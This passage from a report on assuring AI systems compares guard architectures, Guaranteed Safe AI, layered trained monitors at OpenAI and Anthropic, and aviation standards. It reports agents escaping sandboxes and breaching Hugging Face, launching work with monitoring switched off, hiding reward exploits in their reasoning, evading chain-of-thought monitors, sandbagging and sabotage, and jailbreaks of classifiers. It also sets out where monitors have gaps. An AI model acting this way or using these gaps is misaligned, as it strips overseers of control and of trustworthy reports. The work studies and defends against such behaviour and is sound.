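This simplicity wastes space. In a square field 400 metres across, a 65-metre margin on every side leaves the AI pilot only about 46% of the area. A monitor that took the aircraft's direction into account could let the AI pilot fly along the fence, but would be harder to verify.

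The monitor also covers only one hazard. The aircraft could stay inside the fence and still hit someone there, so somebody has to keep people out or find another way to protect them. The case works because the designers chose a setting where position is nearly all that matters. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend making such choices early. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception if it shares the road with cars and pedestrians, but not if it runs on an isolated track.

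### Why the monitor needs its own view of the world

A guard needs a model of the world to decide whether an action is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this model into two parts. The local model describes the current surroundings, such as the positions of nearby cars. The domain model describes how things behave, such as how quickly a car can brake on a wet road. People can usually write the domain model and have it reviewed. The local model has to be built from sensor data, which a self-driving car normally needs machine learning to interpret.

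An assuredly guarded system, such as the geofenced aircraft, has guards that use no AI for perception or action. If a guard is so well assured that engineers can consider it "possibly perfect", they can make very strong claims about the whole system. In an unassuredly guarded system, the guards themselves depend on AI, typically to perceive their surroundings. An example is a self-driving car whose guard relies on AI to find pedestrians.

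Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures on this basis:

| Architecture | Arrangement | Can developers assure it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI perceives and acts without a guard | No |
| 2 | A conventional backup guard with its own view of the world can override the AI | Yes, if the guard covers the hazards and responds acceptably |
| 3 | A conventional guard checks the AI's actions against the AI's own local model | No |
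| 4 | Architecture 3 with the backup guard from Architecture 2 | Yes, because of the backup guard |
| 5 | As Architecture 3, but a different AI perception system builds a separate local model for the guard | No |
| 6 | As Architecture 3, but different AI perception systems build the shared local model together | Weakly |
| 7 | Architecture 6 with the backup guard from Architecture 2 | Yes, because of the backup guard |
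| 8 | As Architecture 7, but with several backup guards, and an assured detector that selects the one for the current conditions | Yes |

They favour Architectures 4, 7 and 8, in ascending order of preference. All three contain an assured backup guard, and the other layers mainly make that guard's interventions rarer or gentler.

Architecture 3 is a mistake because its guard depends on the local model it receives. The design is tempting because the guard can be a short program that engineers have proved correct, but the proof shows only that the program draws the right conclusion from that model. If the AI has missed a pedestrian, the local model won't include her, and the guard will approve a path that hits her even though it is working exactly as proved.

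Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem of faulty perception with the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across the road. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the lidar (a laser scanner) classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. The software never determined where she was heading, so a guard using the same local model would have had no predicted path for her to compare with the car's.

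Architecture 5 gives the guard a separate local model, but that model also comes from AI, and nobody has assured it. In Architecture 6, the perception systems may correct one another's mistakes, though Bloomfield and Rushby doubt anyone can show that the systems fail independently.

The accounts office uses Architecture 2 for payments, because the approved list doesn't depend on how the agent interprets an invoice. Suppose the firm instead asked the agent whether each invoice was genuine, and had the monitor block the payment if the agent answered no. The monitor's code would be even shorter, but the firm would have moved to Architecture 3, and an invoice that deceived the agent would also get past the monitor.

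Guardrails inside a language model have the same weakness, because they depend on the model's own interpretation of the situation. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that these guardrails can be useful but say nobody can assure the benefit. They worry that as models improve, developers will trust them and remove external checks. For general-purpose models, they recommend an external guard similar to Architecture 5 but expect only weak assurance from it.

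Even an assured guard may be unsatisfactory if it prevents only a few kinds of harm. Automatic emergency braking is a natural backup for a self-driving car because simple sensors can detect an obstacle ahead, but forward collisions are only one kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories. The American Automobile Association found current emergency braking somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and completely ineffective against sideways collisions at junctions. A car can also do harm without hitting anything, and San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency services.

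Accidents can begin in many ways, but in the last second before a collision a car can do little except brake or swerve. So a guard might not need to identify how the danger arose if it could reliably select the right emergency response. Bloomfield and Rushby think a set of such guards could be acceptable if developers could assure that the right response is selected. This is the idea behind Architecture 8. One guard might use radar and hard braking in traffic, while another monitors the road further ahead on a motorway and slows the car earlier.

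### Weaker layers in front of the assured one

A crude guard is easier to accept if it rarely has to act. Nuclear power plants achieve this with three systems, which Bloomfield and Rushby use as a model for AI. The operational control system runs the plant efficiently and safely. If the plant begins to drift, a limitation system brings it back within a safe range while it keeps generating power. If the plant still breaches a safety limit, the shutdown system starts a safe shutdown.

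Engineers build all three carefully, but the plant relies on the shutdown system to meet its dependability goals. That system can be comparatively simple because it doesn't need a detailed picture of the reactor core. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the protective limits concern quantities such as pressure, temperature and flow.

The limitation system is useful because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive. Its developers only have to show that it keeps shutdowns to a tolerable number, which requires only modest evidence. An AI layer could play the same role in another system, since its mistakes would usually cause an unnecessary intervention by the assured guard rather than an accident.

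Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from driving. The main AI system sees a cardboard box on the road and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system sees only an obstruction, so it will brake hard when the car gets close. A second, more cautious AI system could change lanes before that happens. If the second system fails, the passengers get an unpleasant jolt, but the emergency system still protects them.

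The accounts office could add an AI reviewer that flags odd invoices for a clerk before the agent drafts a payment. The reviewer would miss some, but the approved list would still stop any payment to an unlisted account. The staff would have fewer blocked payments to sort out, so they would have less reason to start approving exceptions without looking.

The number of demands still affects safety. If a guard fails on one demand in 10,000, it would fail about once in 10,000 years with one demand a year, but about once a century with 100 demands a year. A developer who takes no credit for the AI's good behaviour therefore needs either some limit on how often the AI will call on the guard or a guard reliable enough for constant use.

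### Guaranteed Safe AI

A geofence and an approved list both work because someone can write down in advance which actions are acceptable. For much of what a general-purpose system does, this depends on the consequences. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to check those too. Their design has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world.
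- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks whether the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

The verifier might produce a proof that the AI will always meet the specification, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it won't. A weaker option is an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computing time. As with an external monitor, it doesn't matter how developers built the AI, and nobody has to understand its inner workings.

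For the accounts office, this would allow rules that no list can express. For example, the firm might require that no combination of payments leaves it unable to pay wages at the end of the month. To check a payment against that rule, the verifier would need a model of the firm's income, its bills and their due dates.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but with better engineering theory the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

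The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom, causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally verified against the laws of physics rank higher still. They also rank specifications, from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. The firm's payment rule, a hand-written specification of one limited property, is in the lower half of that scale.

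They show how to allow for errors in the world model. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error chance of one in 1,000, that is about 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000. Guarantees over many steps therefore need either an extremely accurate model or regular fresh checks.

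People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could specify a range of things a person might do, and the verifier could check that the system is safe for all of them. The office's model wouldn't need to predict whether a clerk will approve a payment if the firm would be safe either way. This could work well for a few simple choices. But for an agent that writes emails to strangers, the range of possible reactions may be so wide that the verifier could approve almost nothing.

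Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal "speculative". They argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that it covers only three of the eight steps in engineering a critical system: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the system against them. They see no explicit treatment of hazard analysis, of checking that the requirements deal with the hazards, or of the overall assurance case. These are, in their view, the most difficult steps and the most likely to go wrong. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. A verifier whose specification also omitted this hazard would have approved the design.

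The proposal partly answers this criticism. Dalrymple and colleagues require the specification to reflect society's view of acceptable risk, and the world model to cover all future effects relevant to that specification. But these are standards for the finished specification and world model, and somebody still has to discover which effects are relevant.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the broader objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because the accurate model might exist only inside a neural network, where no one could audit it. They accept that modelling people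 may involve a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has an associated research programme called Safeguarded AI. Other researchers are working towards world models that a verifier could use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn both a predictive model and a simplified symbolic version of it that can be formally analysed. It cites earlier work in which researchers measured the error in such simplified models and guaranteed that certain changes to an agent's behaviour were safe. This is evidence that parts of the approach can work, but the combined system is still a research vision.

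A learned world model also brings back the problem of Architecture 3. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe to use, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. If the verifier relies on a learned model that nobody has assured, the system is unassuredly guarded in Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, even if every proof is correct.

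## The case for several imperfect monitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely heavily on monitors that are trained models. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, their systems are "unassuredly guarded", because nobody has verified the monitors. All of these monitors miss some of the behaviour they are meant to catch. The case for using them is that only a capable model can judge open-ended behaviour. A developer can measure how well several of them work together and use the result as evidence in the safety case.

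In the accounts office, for example, an email from the agent could reveal a client's planned merger just by mentioning a lawyer's name and a date. Only a monitor with some information about the client's business would detect the leak.

Suppose that, without any monitors, the agent would cause ten serious harms a year, of which two would be payments to unlisted accounts and eight would be harms of other kinds. A perfect payment monitor would prevent two of the ten, while an AI reviewer that caught 80% of each kind would prevent eight. Together they would prevent 8.4 on average, so supporters of layering have no reason to give up simple monitors. They disagree with Bloomfield and Rushby about the 6.4 harms that only the AI reviewer would prevent, because a safety case that gives no credit to AI components could not count those as prevented.

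Trained monitors can also find problems that nobody anticipated. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes work at OpenAI with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models can identify another model's mistakes from how users respond to it. If a supplier replies "Why have you sent me this?", a reviewer could investigate even though no rule covers what the agent sent.

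Testing can substitute for proof when the claim about a monitor is modest, although no feasible test can support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. If testers send a monitor 3,000 harmful emails and it catches them all, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 emails of that kind. A firm relies on similar evidence when it audits a sample of its clerks' work without proof that the clerks are reliable. The calculation assumes that the test emails resemble the ones the monitor will face, which is hard to arrange when a fraudster can choose what to write.

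### How imperfect layers combine

Defence in depth means using several protections so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, calls it critical because models still occasionally misbehave despite progress in training them to behave as intended.

If any monitor can raise the alarm, adding monitors reduces the number of misses. Three monitors that each miss 20% of harmful emails would together miss only 0.8% if their misses were unrelated. Monitors trained on similar data will probably miss some of the same emails, so the real figure would be higher.

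OpenAI mostly uses a different arrangement, in which a monitor that needs little computing power screens the traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. This saves computing and staff time but misses more harmful cases. Suppose the agent sends 10,000 emails a month and ten of them are harmful. The first monitor flags 95% of the harmful emails and 5% of the harmless ones, about 509 in all. The second monitor examines those and flags 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. A clerk then has to read about 19 emails instead of 10,000. But the two monitors together catch only 85.5% of the harmful emails, fewer than either would catch alone.

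*Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it catches by the share of acceptable behaviour it clears. Random guessing scores 0.25. The score is useful for comparing monitors, but a safety case needs the two figures separately, because a monitor that catches all misbehaviour but wrongly flags half of acceptable behaviour scores 0.5, the same as one that raises no false alarms but misses half the misbehaviour.

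### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's current system grew out of a single reviewer. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that in March 2026 the company had a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking read its internal coding agents' sessions after they ended and send suspicious ones to people. In July, agents in an internal security test escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. The system that OpenAI described in October has four automated layers and a human response:

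| Layer | What it examines | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Flagged activity goes to the reviewer, with a random 5% of the rest |
| 1: reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases go to an investigating agent |
| 2: investigating agents | The purpose of the task and the agent's available transcripts | Serious cases go to layer 3 or, for some work, straight to people |
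| 3: automated investigation | Network logs, other system records and past incidents | An investigating agent decides whether to alert a person |
| Human responders | The evidence and the affected systems | People contain the incident |

The random 5% sample lets OpenAI look for behaviour that the probes miss. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, the company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Random sampling works best for misbehaviour that happens often. If the probes miss something that occurs only once, the sample has a 5% chance of including it, compared with a 95% chance of including at least one instance if it occurs in 60 separate pieces of activity.

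NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, straight to the reviewer without using the probes. It does the same with frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which the most capable models learn by trial and error. Problems that the probes would have missed therefore still reach the reviewer in the work that OpenAI has most reason to worry about.

The reviewer sees the context the agent had when it acted, which matters because the same action can be harmless or serious depending on the instructions. For example, deleting a folder is fine if a clerk asked for it.

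OpenAI has separate investigating agents for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for events that may need an immediate response, such as an escape from a sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger. Without this division, responders might overlook an emergency among many reports of merely odd behaviour.

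For sensitive work, layer 3 checks the agent's transcript against records from outside the conversation. The transcript might describe a routine file transfer while the network log shows a connection to an unknown server. An agent that misled the reviewer would still leave traces in the log, unless it could also alter the log.

High-priority security alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically while people investigate.

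During training, OpenAI doesn't reduce a model's reward when a monitor flags its behaviour. The company has seen agents keep exploiting flaws in their rewards while hiding this in their reasoning, and it worries that penalties would teach models to conceal misconduct. But the flagged attempt stays in training and keeps its reward, so training may reinforce the misconduct.

OpenAI has adapted a reduced version of its monitoring for some outside users of its most capable models, but it doesn't routinely send their flagged cases to its own human reviewers. Where the setup allows, the system can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, and businesses can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The accounts office would therefore need somebody to answer alerts, including at night if the agent works then.

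### Coverage and cost

Diario TI reports that the July incident began in a security evaluation where OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) analyzes the incident, including safeguard coverage in internal evaluations.

Gaps in coverage can matter more than a monitor's accuracy. If a monitor covers 95% of an agent's work and misses 1% of the harm there, about 6% of all harm goes undetected, most of it in the work the monitor doesn't cover. This assumes that harm is equally likely throughout the agent's work.

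OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation involving models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most workloads that use models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

New gaps in monitoring can appear because agents can start further work themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports several cases in which OpenAI's agents launched new deployments with monitoring turned off. OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload and automatically terminate any workload that falls short.

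Monitoring on this scale is expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitors needed a fifth as much computing power as the agent they watch. An agent that cost £100,000 a year to run would then cost another £20,000 to monitor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by the blog thezvi that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring.

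### A replay and a real escape

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from July with the new monitors running. It alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the real incident. OpenAI believes this would have given responders time to intervene well before the agents reached outside services.

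The replay is good evidence that monitors of this kind could have detected the escape if OpenAI had been using them. It also supports the argument for capable monitors. The agents exploited an unknown weakness in the sandbox, so a rule written in advance might well have missed what they were doing.

But OpenAI strengthened the monitors after the incident, so the replay tested them on a case their designers already knew. The replay shows much less about how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar escape. Agents in a recording can't change their behaviour in response to monitoring. And a monitor that missed half of all escapes would have an even chance of passing a single replay. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the result.

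The replay also leaves out the people who would have received the alert. In July, the agents used an internal software service so heavily that it failed. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI investigated and locked the service down, but didn't yet know how large the problem was. The company later admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

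A real event in September is better evidence in some respects. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The Tribune reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened security.

Nobody had staged this escape, and both people and software responded to it. The monitoring made up for the sandbox's failure by detecting the escape, but the model was already on the internet when the alert came. A detected escape also doesn't show how many others went undetected.

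OpenAI also looks for misses through methods including simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. Its *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes auditor agents that alter a task, observe how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. If the agents provoke misbehaviour, researchers can test whether the safeguards would detect and contain it. OpenAI plans to make such audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

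OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. Its internal traffic reflects how its researchers work, so the results may not apply to other workplaces, such as an accounts office.

Planted tests avoid the wait for rare failures, but a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is meant to check, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although the researchers had some reason to expect the opposite. A test can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave.

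### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published more complete error figures for a narrower task. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that stops people from using its model Claude to get help with weapons of mass destruction. One classifier checks what the user writes, and another checks Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

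In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic attacks, 86% succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers led Claude to refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

Human attackers were a harder test. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks on an earlier prototype, no one found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on every forbidden question. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a more usable version in February 2025, four participants got past it on all eight questions, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

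Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that uses a filter like OpenAI's. A low-compute probe of Claude's internal activity screens every exchange, and a more capable classifier examines the suspicious ones. The classifier reads the question and answer together, so it can catch an answer that looks harmless without the question. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used about 1% more compute. Over 1,700 hours of attacks produced one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

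False refusals and extra compute both fell sharply between the two versions, which supports the claim that developers can improve trained monitors by measuring them. The classifiers also block an answer before the user has all of it, which supports a stronger safety claim than an alert would.

But Anthropic's task is easier than monitoring an office agent. The forbidden subject is fairly well defined, and refusing to answer nearly always leaves the system in a safe state, whereas stopping an office agent on payday does not.

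### What the evidence lacks for an integrity level

In its September 2026 proposal for safety cases for frontier training, OpenAI treats aviation's standards of evidence as an aspiration and doesn't claim to meet them. In its November account of managing frontier risk, it places monitoring alongside model alignment, sandboxing and blocking safeguards, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on any one of them. In a safety case for a training run, the sandbox could support a claim that the model is unlikely to get out, and monitoring could support a claim that people will find out in time if it does.

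Whether a response comes in time depends on the harm. Car engineers use a fault tolerant time interval, the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. OpenAI is moving towards checks every 30 minutes. If an alert then takes 15 minutes to reach a person and the review starts three minutes later, 48 minutes could pass before anyone looks at the problem. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took more than 30 hours to breach Hugging Face, but it is far too slow for a bank transfer.

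To claim an integrity level, the developer would also have to set a safety requirement in advance, such as alerting a person within 20 minutes of any escape. It would then have to show how it specified, built and verified every part of the system that the requirement depends on. Showing this is difficult for a trained reviewer, as it is for the agent the reviewer watches.

Error rates don't make up for this, even when they resemble the numbers in a standard. Anthropic's 4.4% would fall within the SIL 1 band of IEC 61508, which covers average probabilities of failure on demand from 1% to 10%. But those targets concern random hardware failures, and the 4.4% is an average over attacks that a language model generated. Someone who finds an attack that works can reuse it, and the failure rate against that person may be close to 100%.

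Measurements of a trained monitor also go out of date. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be sufficient for the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. If the accounts office's supplier replaced the agent's model, the firm would have to retest its AI reviewer before claiming the same credit for it, but would not have to retest its payment checker.

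## The case for assuring the AI system itself

If a firm can replace its agent's model without retesting its payment checker, it has little reason to gather evidence about the agent. Under the car industry's D and QM split, it would hardly need any. Critics accept that monitors are useful but argue that having one shouldn't exempt an AI system from its own assurance requirement. The claim made for a monitor often depends on facts about the AI that also need evidence, such as where it makes mistakes, what it can break into and whether its written reasoning reveals its intentions.

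### A neural network in an aircraft

In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) examine the usual ways of combining trusted and untrusted components in aircraft, and ask what changes when the untrusted component is a neural network. They find the evidence for runtime assurance in aviation compelling, and cite a system that stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. But they describe two situations in which monitoring a neural network saves much less assurance work than it seems to.

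One difficulty arises when the monitor and the AI share processing. A neural network usually sits between pieces of ordinary software that prepare its inputs and tidy its outputs, for example by rejecting impossible values. The monitor needs some of the same operations, so the developer may give it the same prepared data. If the developer then raises the shared software to the monitor's assurance level, part of a function that was supposed to need no assurance must undergo the most rigorous development. If the shared software stays at the lower level, the monitor can't be considered any better assured than the software it relies on.

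Suppose the accounts office's agent and monitor use the same code to read amounts, and a German supplier asks for €48.000,00. If the code treats the full stop as a decimal point, the monitor registers a payment of €48 and doesn't require a signature. The bank reads the order correctly and pays €48,000. Fenn and colleagues suggest moving the operations that the monitor needs into a separate, highly assured component, and leaving routine work such as rescaling data with the AI. Doing this for the code that reads amounts would take little work.

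The other situation is when the decision to intervene is complicated. If there are several monitors and several fallbacks, the logic that chooses between them may have to weigh uncertain information, and may need machine learning to do so. Assuring the whole arrangement is then at least as hard as assuring the AI function. The office would face this problem if a monitor had to choose whether to send, delay or shorten an email to a client, when a late reply could lose the contract. Fenn and colleagues are more hopeful about decisions that engineers can specify precisely, because it may be possible to prove that even a neural network makes them correctly.

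A monitor can also depend on tests of the AI to set its limits. Developers test the network, find the conditions in which it performs badly, and have the monitor hand over control in those conditions. The monitor may apply these limits perfectly, but the tests used to set them were part of the AI's development and may have been done only to the AI's lower standard of rigour. If a trial shows that the office's agent misreads handwritten invoices, the monitor can send those to a clerk, but whether this makes the office safe depends on how thorough the trial was.

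### Aviation's conditions for a less assured function

Suppose that the monitor, the switch and the fallback must all meet Level A, aviation's highest. According to Fenn and colleagues, current practice then sets three conditions:

- The AI function must meet at least Level C, and the designer can take credit for a reduction only once.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the AI function, in all operating conditions.
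- No failure condition of the AI function may cause the monitor to fail.

The Level C floor rules out the car industry's D and QM split. The restriction on credit stops designers from applying the same reduction repeatedly. For example, a designer might lower an AI landing system from Level A to Level C by pairing it with an independent conventional one. Adding a monitor inside the AI system would not then allow the designer to lower the neural network further.

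Even Level C may not be achievable. Fenn and colleagues found no agreed way to show what level of assurance a neural network had achieved, or any broadly accepted way to determine its failure rate. Europe's aviation regulator had begun to define "learning assurance", a development process for trained components, but in 2023 its guidance didn't cover the most critical uses.

The detection condition is hard to meet because a monitor that catches 95% of failures does not satisfy it. In aviation, a failure condition is one that affects the aircraft or the people in it, so the monitor can ignore clumsy flying that has no such effect. But many detectors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves trained models, and others need a complete description of the conditions the aircraft will meet. Some inputs also resemble the training data but still cause surprising mistakes, and it is hard to specify a check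 for a mistake nobody has foreseen. A geofence avoids this problem, but only for the hazard of crossing a set boundary.

Fenn and colleagues think engineers can in principle isolate the monitor from the AI so that the AI's failures don't reach it. They say it's unclear whether the other conditions are feasible for AI functions.

The paper considers the established architectures valid in principle, though in need of adjustment, and holds that an AI function without any monitor may be acceptable where little is at stake. The conditions also come from one industry's rules for its worst hazards, and no regulator imposes them on an accounts office. The finding that applies beyond that industry is that a supposedly separate monitor can depend on the AI's software or on tests of the AI.

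### When the next model is harder to monitor

A monitor that is adequate for one model may not be adequate for its successor. The payment checker compares account numbers in the same way whichever model drafted the order, but the firm's safety case also claims that the agent cannot edit the approved list or reach the bank by another route. Whether that claim is true depends on the agent's abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as able to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, given the right tools and access. An agent with those abilities might get past protections that stopped its predecessor. When the firm changes models, it can keep the checker's code, but it has to re-examine everything that stops the agent from tampering with the check or bypassing it.

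Monitors that read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) depend on the model even more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) explains that OpenAI trains its models on the results of their reasoning and tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. A safety argument that relies on monitoring this reasoning therefore depends on how the developer trained the model. A firm could verify every line of its monitor's code and still not know whether the agent's written reasoning was honest.

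Pachocki reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on this kind of monitoring. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions. Models are also getting better at controlling their reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

OpenAI found Astra less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and called the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that the risk may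 largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to evade monitors. They provide little evidence of how often it would try unprompted.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning it more reliably behaves as its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), models may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor.

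It's hard to measure these two trends separately. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and monitors flagged 80 cases, while Astra misbehaved 80 times and monitors flagged 40. Flags would fall by half, although misbehaviour had fallen by only a fifth. OpenAI has other evidence of better alignment from purpose-built tests, but it acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

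Improving the model itself can still reduce the risk of harms that the office has no monitor for, such as the agent emailing out a client's file after reading instructions hidden in an invoice. OpenAI tested Astra against automated attacks that similarly hide instructions in material the model reads. The share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about two in 1,000 would now succeed, down from about 38.

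OpenAI runs its production safety benchmarks without system-level safeguards, so that the model has to meet the company's standard by itself. It calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer. OpenAI relies heavily on monitors, but it doesn't lower its standard for the model because of them.

### OpenAI's proposed threshold

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay dated 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits on their models' capabilities. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

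Pachocki would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He also expects the main current methods of checking alignment to degrade further. If he is right, developers will have to design monitors for the next models before they know what those models can do.

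Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Altman added in a post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that monitorability and alignment would limit progress in the immediate term.

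The proposal is far from a working standard. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that it does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer broke the agreement. The Greek outlet Infocom reports that OpenAI's perplexity figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites the head of Microsoft's AI division as saying that different developers' scores are not directly comparable.

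Pachocki acknowledges the problem of comparing developers, and also that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without improving their perplexity. The second problem matters more for monitoring, because two models could have the same score even if one was much better at planning how to evade a monitor.

Despite these gaps, the proposal requires developers to show that the model can be monitored. This supports the view that a monitor doesn't remove the need for evidence about the AI. But it is a narrower requirement than showing that the model would be safe without monitors. It is also barely relevant to the office's payment checker, which never reads the agent's reasoning.

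### What the York researchers ask for

Safety researchers at the University of York have criticised AI developers' safety cases, but their demands do not make them opponents of relying on monitors.

Feakins and colleagues want evidence about the model from its whole lifecycle, including how developers changed its training to limit dangerous capabilities. One example they give is considering, before building a new kind of model, whether better performance would come with reasoning that is harder to read. A developer who did this would account for monitorability when designing the model, rather than discover after training that it had been lost.

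They want developers to consider the system's training, deployment and surrounding organisation together. They object to a separate "pretraining safety case" because the stages affect one another. They also disagree that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable AI, since a dangerous and opaque system may most need a careful organisation around it.

Under this approach, developers should first define where the system will be used and what harm it could do there. They should then eliminate hazards where possible, reduce the remaining risks, and record what is left. A named risk owner decides whether to accept the residual risk. In Britain, the usual test is whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth.

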